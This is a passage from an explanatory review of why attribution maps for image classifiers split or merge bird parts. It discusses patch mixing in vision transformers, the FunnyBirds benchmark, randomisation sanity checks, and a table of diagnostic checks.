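Parts can also merge before anyone computes an attribution map. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) examines networks that outline objects in street scenes. When a layer reduces the resolution, the boundary between two nearby objects can vanish, so they appear connected. If this happened to a sparrow's beak and crown, enlarging the later layers' maps more carefully wouldn't separate them.

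The threshold can also lower the score. Kondapaneni and colleagues used one threshold per method and species, so a cedar waxwing's large belly and small undertail shared the same one. For the maps of the ten most relevant units, the best threshold was 0 for the cedar waxwing and 100 (out of 255) for the song sparrow. A threshold that suits one part may therefore be far from the best for another.

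### Patches that contain two parts

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches regardless of what they contain, so one patch can cover two parts. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 26,459 patches from the DINO family of networks and found that 21.9 per cent contained more than one part.

They then compared each patch's features with the average features of each part, taken from patches well inside it. Patches closer to a boundary resembled the parts more evenly (a rank correlation of −0.38 between the distance to the boundary and the entropy of the similarities). In these patches, the best-matching part also had a smaller lead over the second best (a correlation of 0.36 between distance and lead). These correlations are moderate, so much of the variation must have other causes. Mixed features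 can also be accurate. If half a patch shows a bird's head and half shows its body, features that resemble both describe it correctly, and the error arises only when an analysis assigns the whole patch to one part.

Thin parts are the most likely to be mixed with other parts inside a patch. In a photograph 448 pixels wide with patches 14 pixels wide, a wing stripe 10 pixels wide can't fill a patch. Early masking, which blocks attention between parts, doesn't solve this because the patch already contains pixels from both parts when it enters the network.

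Rawlekar and colleagues replaced the patches with small regions whose boundaries follow contrast in the image. They averaged DINO's features within each region and grouped the regions into parts by similarity. With four parts per bird, agreement with the labelled parts rose from 32.8 to 53.9, where 100 is perfect. Agreement was 39.3 when they used regions only to define the groups, and 42.8 when they used them only to assign pixels to groups. The network was the same in all four cases, so the unit of analysis caused the differences.

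Regions can also introduce errors. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that shadows can create false boundaries and that parts with little contrast can merge. The user must also choose the number of parts in advance, as with NMF (the factorisation that condensed the unit maps in the bird study).

### Birds with removable parts

Nobody knows in advance which parts of an ordinary photograph a network uses. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore built a dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts. They designed 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings. From the 2,592 possible combinations, they picked 50 at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

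A network that has never seen a bird without a beak may react unpredictably to one. Hesse and colleagues therefore randomly removed parts in half of the training images, and accepted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct answer. They measured the importance of part *j* as the drop in the species score when they removed it:

importance*ⱼ* = score(whole bird) − score(bird without part *j*)

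If the score falls from 10 to 7 without the beak and from 10 to 9 without the feet, the beak has an importance of 3 and the feet have an importance of 1. To get the corresponding numbers from an attribution map, Hesse and colleagues added up the map's values inside each part's mask. They then compared the two rankings of the five parts.

This comparison can reveal a merger without using IoU. Suppose a map has the same value at every pixel of a 300-pixel wing and a 100-pixel beak. The wing then appears three times as important as the beak, regardless of how the network uses them. If removing the beak has the larger effect, the map ranks the two parts incorrectly.

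In another test, Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that a map marked as important and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. A part counted as important if it received more than a certain share of the total attribution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses the same tests, tries thresholds from 1 to 50 per cent and picks the one that best balances missing relevant parts against including irrelevant ones.

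The table compares Grad-CAM with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image changes from a blank baseline to the full picture. The correlations are the published scores converted from a 0 to 1 scale back to the usual −1 to 1.

| Network | Same prediction, Grad-CAM | Same prediction, integrated gradients | Rank correlation, Grad-CAM | Rank correlation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
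| VGG-16 | 97% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 94% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each row uses a single network, so the gap of 20 percentage points for ResNet-50 comes from the attribution methods and their thresholds. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it, because when Hesse and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, this score changed by at most 2 points for the two methods they checked. They suspect that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's miss the small parts.

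The rankings were much less reliable. For ResNet-50, they were almost unrelated to the effects of removing parts, although the network classified nearly every test image correctly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't convey relative importance, or that an attribution map is too simple a description of the network. Noise may also contribute. If a network needs only two or three of the five parts, the order of the others is nearly arbitrary.

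A further test used ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by comparing image patches with patches from training images. Of 1,000 patches, 18.5 per cent contained four or five bird parts and 26.3 per cent contained none. Only 510 had a part in common with the training patch they supposedly resembled. Explanations can therefore merge parts even when the parts are clearly defined.

FunnyBirds can't show how often networks merge parts in ordinary photographs. Its training images often show a beak without feet, or feet without a beak, which breaks the correlations that encourage mergers. It also treats both wings as one part, so it doesn't test whether such a grouping is too broad. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume each part contributes separately. This assumption fails if either of two parts is enough for the right answer.

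Later benchmarks use similar designs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method of removing parts to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine common explanation methods. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, to challenge coarse maps. The paper treats the shape's outline as the correct map but rejects this approach for photographs of birds, because a network may also use the background.

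### Networks with random weights

An attribution map might follow the edges in a photograph and have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially in both tests.

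Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a junco, a small songbird, still looked like a bird after several groups of layers had random weights, but the signs of its values had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

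Edges in the image can by themselves produce both splits and mergers. An attribution map that follows edges could outline two white wing stripes separately and a whole head as one shape, even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

Failing a randomisation test doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that ignoring the signs of the values can distort the results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that low resolution makes maps remain more similar after randomisation. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network and still merge parts that the network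 keeps separate.

### Which checks separate the causes?

The following table is an inference from how IoU is calculated and from the cited studies, none of which tests the whole table. It assumes that a low score has only one cause. The probe column refers to a linear probe trained on images in which the parts, or the pieces of a part, vary independently.

| Cause | Precision and recall | Joining maps | Linear probe | Changing the number of components | Editing one part or piece out |
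|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores the part | both near 0 | no real gain | may succeed or fail | still no match | output stays the same |
| Network splits the part | high precision, low recall | score rises | can tell which piece is missing | similar split over a wide range | output falls, perhaps more for one piece |
| Network merges parts | low precision, high recall | no gain | can't tell the parts apart | similar merger over a wide range | output falls for either part |
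| Method splits the part | high precision, low recall | score rises | finds the part, but can't tell which piece is missing | split depends on the number and the starting values | output falls similarly for each piece |
| Method merges parts | low precision, high recall | no gain | separates the parts | parts separate with more components | output may fall for only one part |
| Map too coarse | usually low precision, high recall | no gain | finds the part in a layer with a finer grid | little change | output falls for the part, but not for its surroundings |
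| Threshold too low | low precision, high recall | no gain | finds the part | little change | output falls |
| Threshold too high | high precision, low recall | little gain | finds the part | little change | output falls |
| Outline groups regions | high precision, low recall | score rises | can tell which region is missing | regions stay separate | one region may be enough for the right answer |

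Precision and recall are the easiest measures to compute, but they can't distinguish a split in the network from a split made by the method. A probe is better suited to telling them apart. Testing whether the network uses the part at all requires editing.

The number of components gives weaker evidence than the table may suggest, because NMF can divide regions that no unit separates. A split between beak and crown at 25 components would therefore be convincing only if some unit maps also covered the beak alone.

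The rows for a network split and an overly broad outline are almost the same, as one would expect if the two problems are often the same mismatch. Drawing a separate mask for each region would raise the score in both cases, so deciding whether the expert's grouping is useful requires knowledge of birds.

### The wing stripes, and the beak and crown

Kondapaneni and colleagues ran only part of one check in the table, the one on the number of components. They reported only how the overlap scores changed, which doesn't show whether the Bohemian waxwing's two stripes joined or the white-crowned sparrow's beak separated from its crown. They reported no precision or recall, joined-map scores, linear probes, edited photographs or test with random weights. They did choose thresholds on held-out photographs, which makes a badly wrong threshold less likely for a species as a whole.

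The network probably uses the wing stripes, since each example map covers one stripe and both therefore seem to have contributed to the answer. The split could still come from either the network or NMF. To find out which, one could edit one stripe out of some photographs and the other stripe out of others, then train a probe to identify the missing stripe. If the probe succeeded on new photographs, the network would contain separate information about the two stripes. If the probe could detect only that a stripe was missing, but not which one, NMF would be the more likely cause.

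The outline also lowered the score, but separate masks for the two stripes would probably recover less than half of the drop, because the maps also highlight areas outside both stripes.

A coarse map is harder to rule out for the beak and crown because they are next to each other. A blurred map of the crown should spread in all directions, including onto the cheek and the background above the head. A merged map should reach the tip of the beak but leave out feathers that are closer to the crown. Kondapaneni and colleagues didn't measure this, but the published masks would make it possible.

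If the map follows the beak, the next step is to change the beak's colour in the photograph but not the crown's. If the score for "white-crowned sparrow" stayed the same, the network probably wouldn't need the orange colour, though it might still use the beak's shape. If the score fell, the network would be using the colour, but the merger could still come from either the network or NMF.

A probe could decide between these two explanations if it were trained on images in which the beak and the crown vary independently, such as edited pairs like those Klotz and colleagues made to test sparse autoencoders. If the probe couldn't tell a changed beak from a changed crown, the network has probably merged them. If it could, the merged map more likely comes from NMF, or from units that each carry both parts in different proportions.
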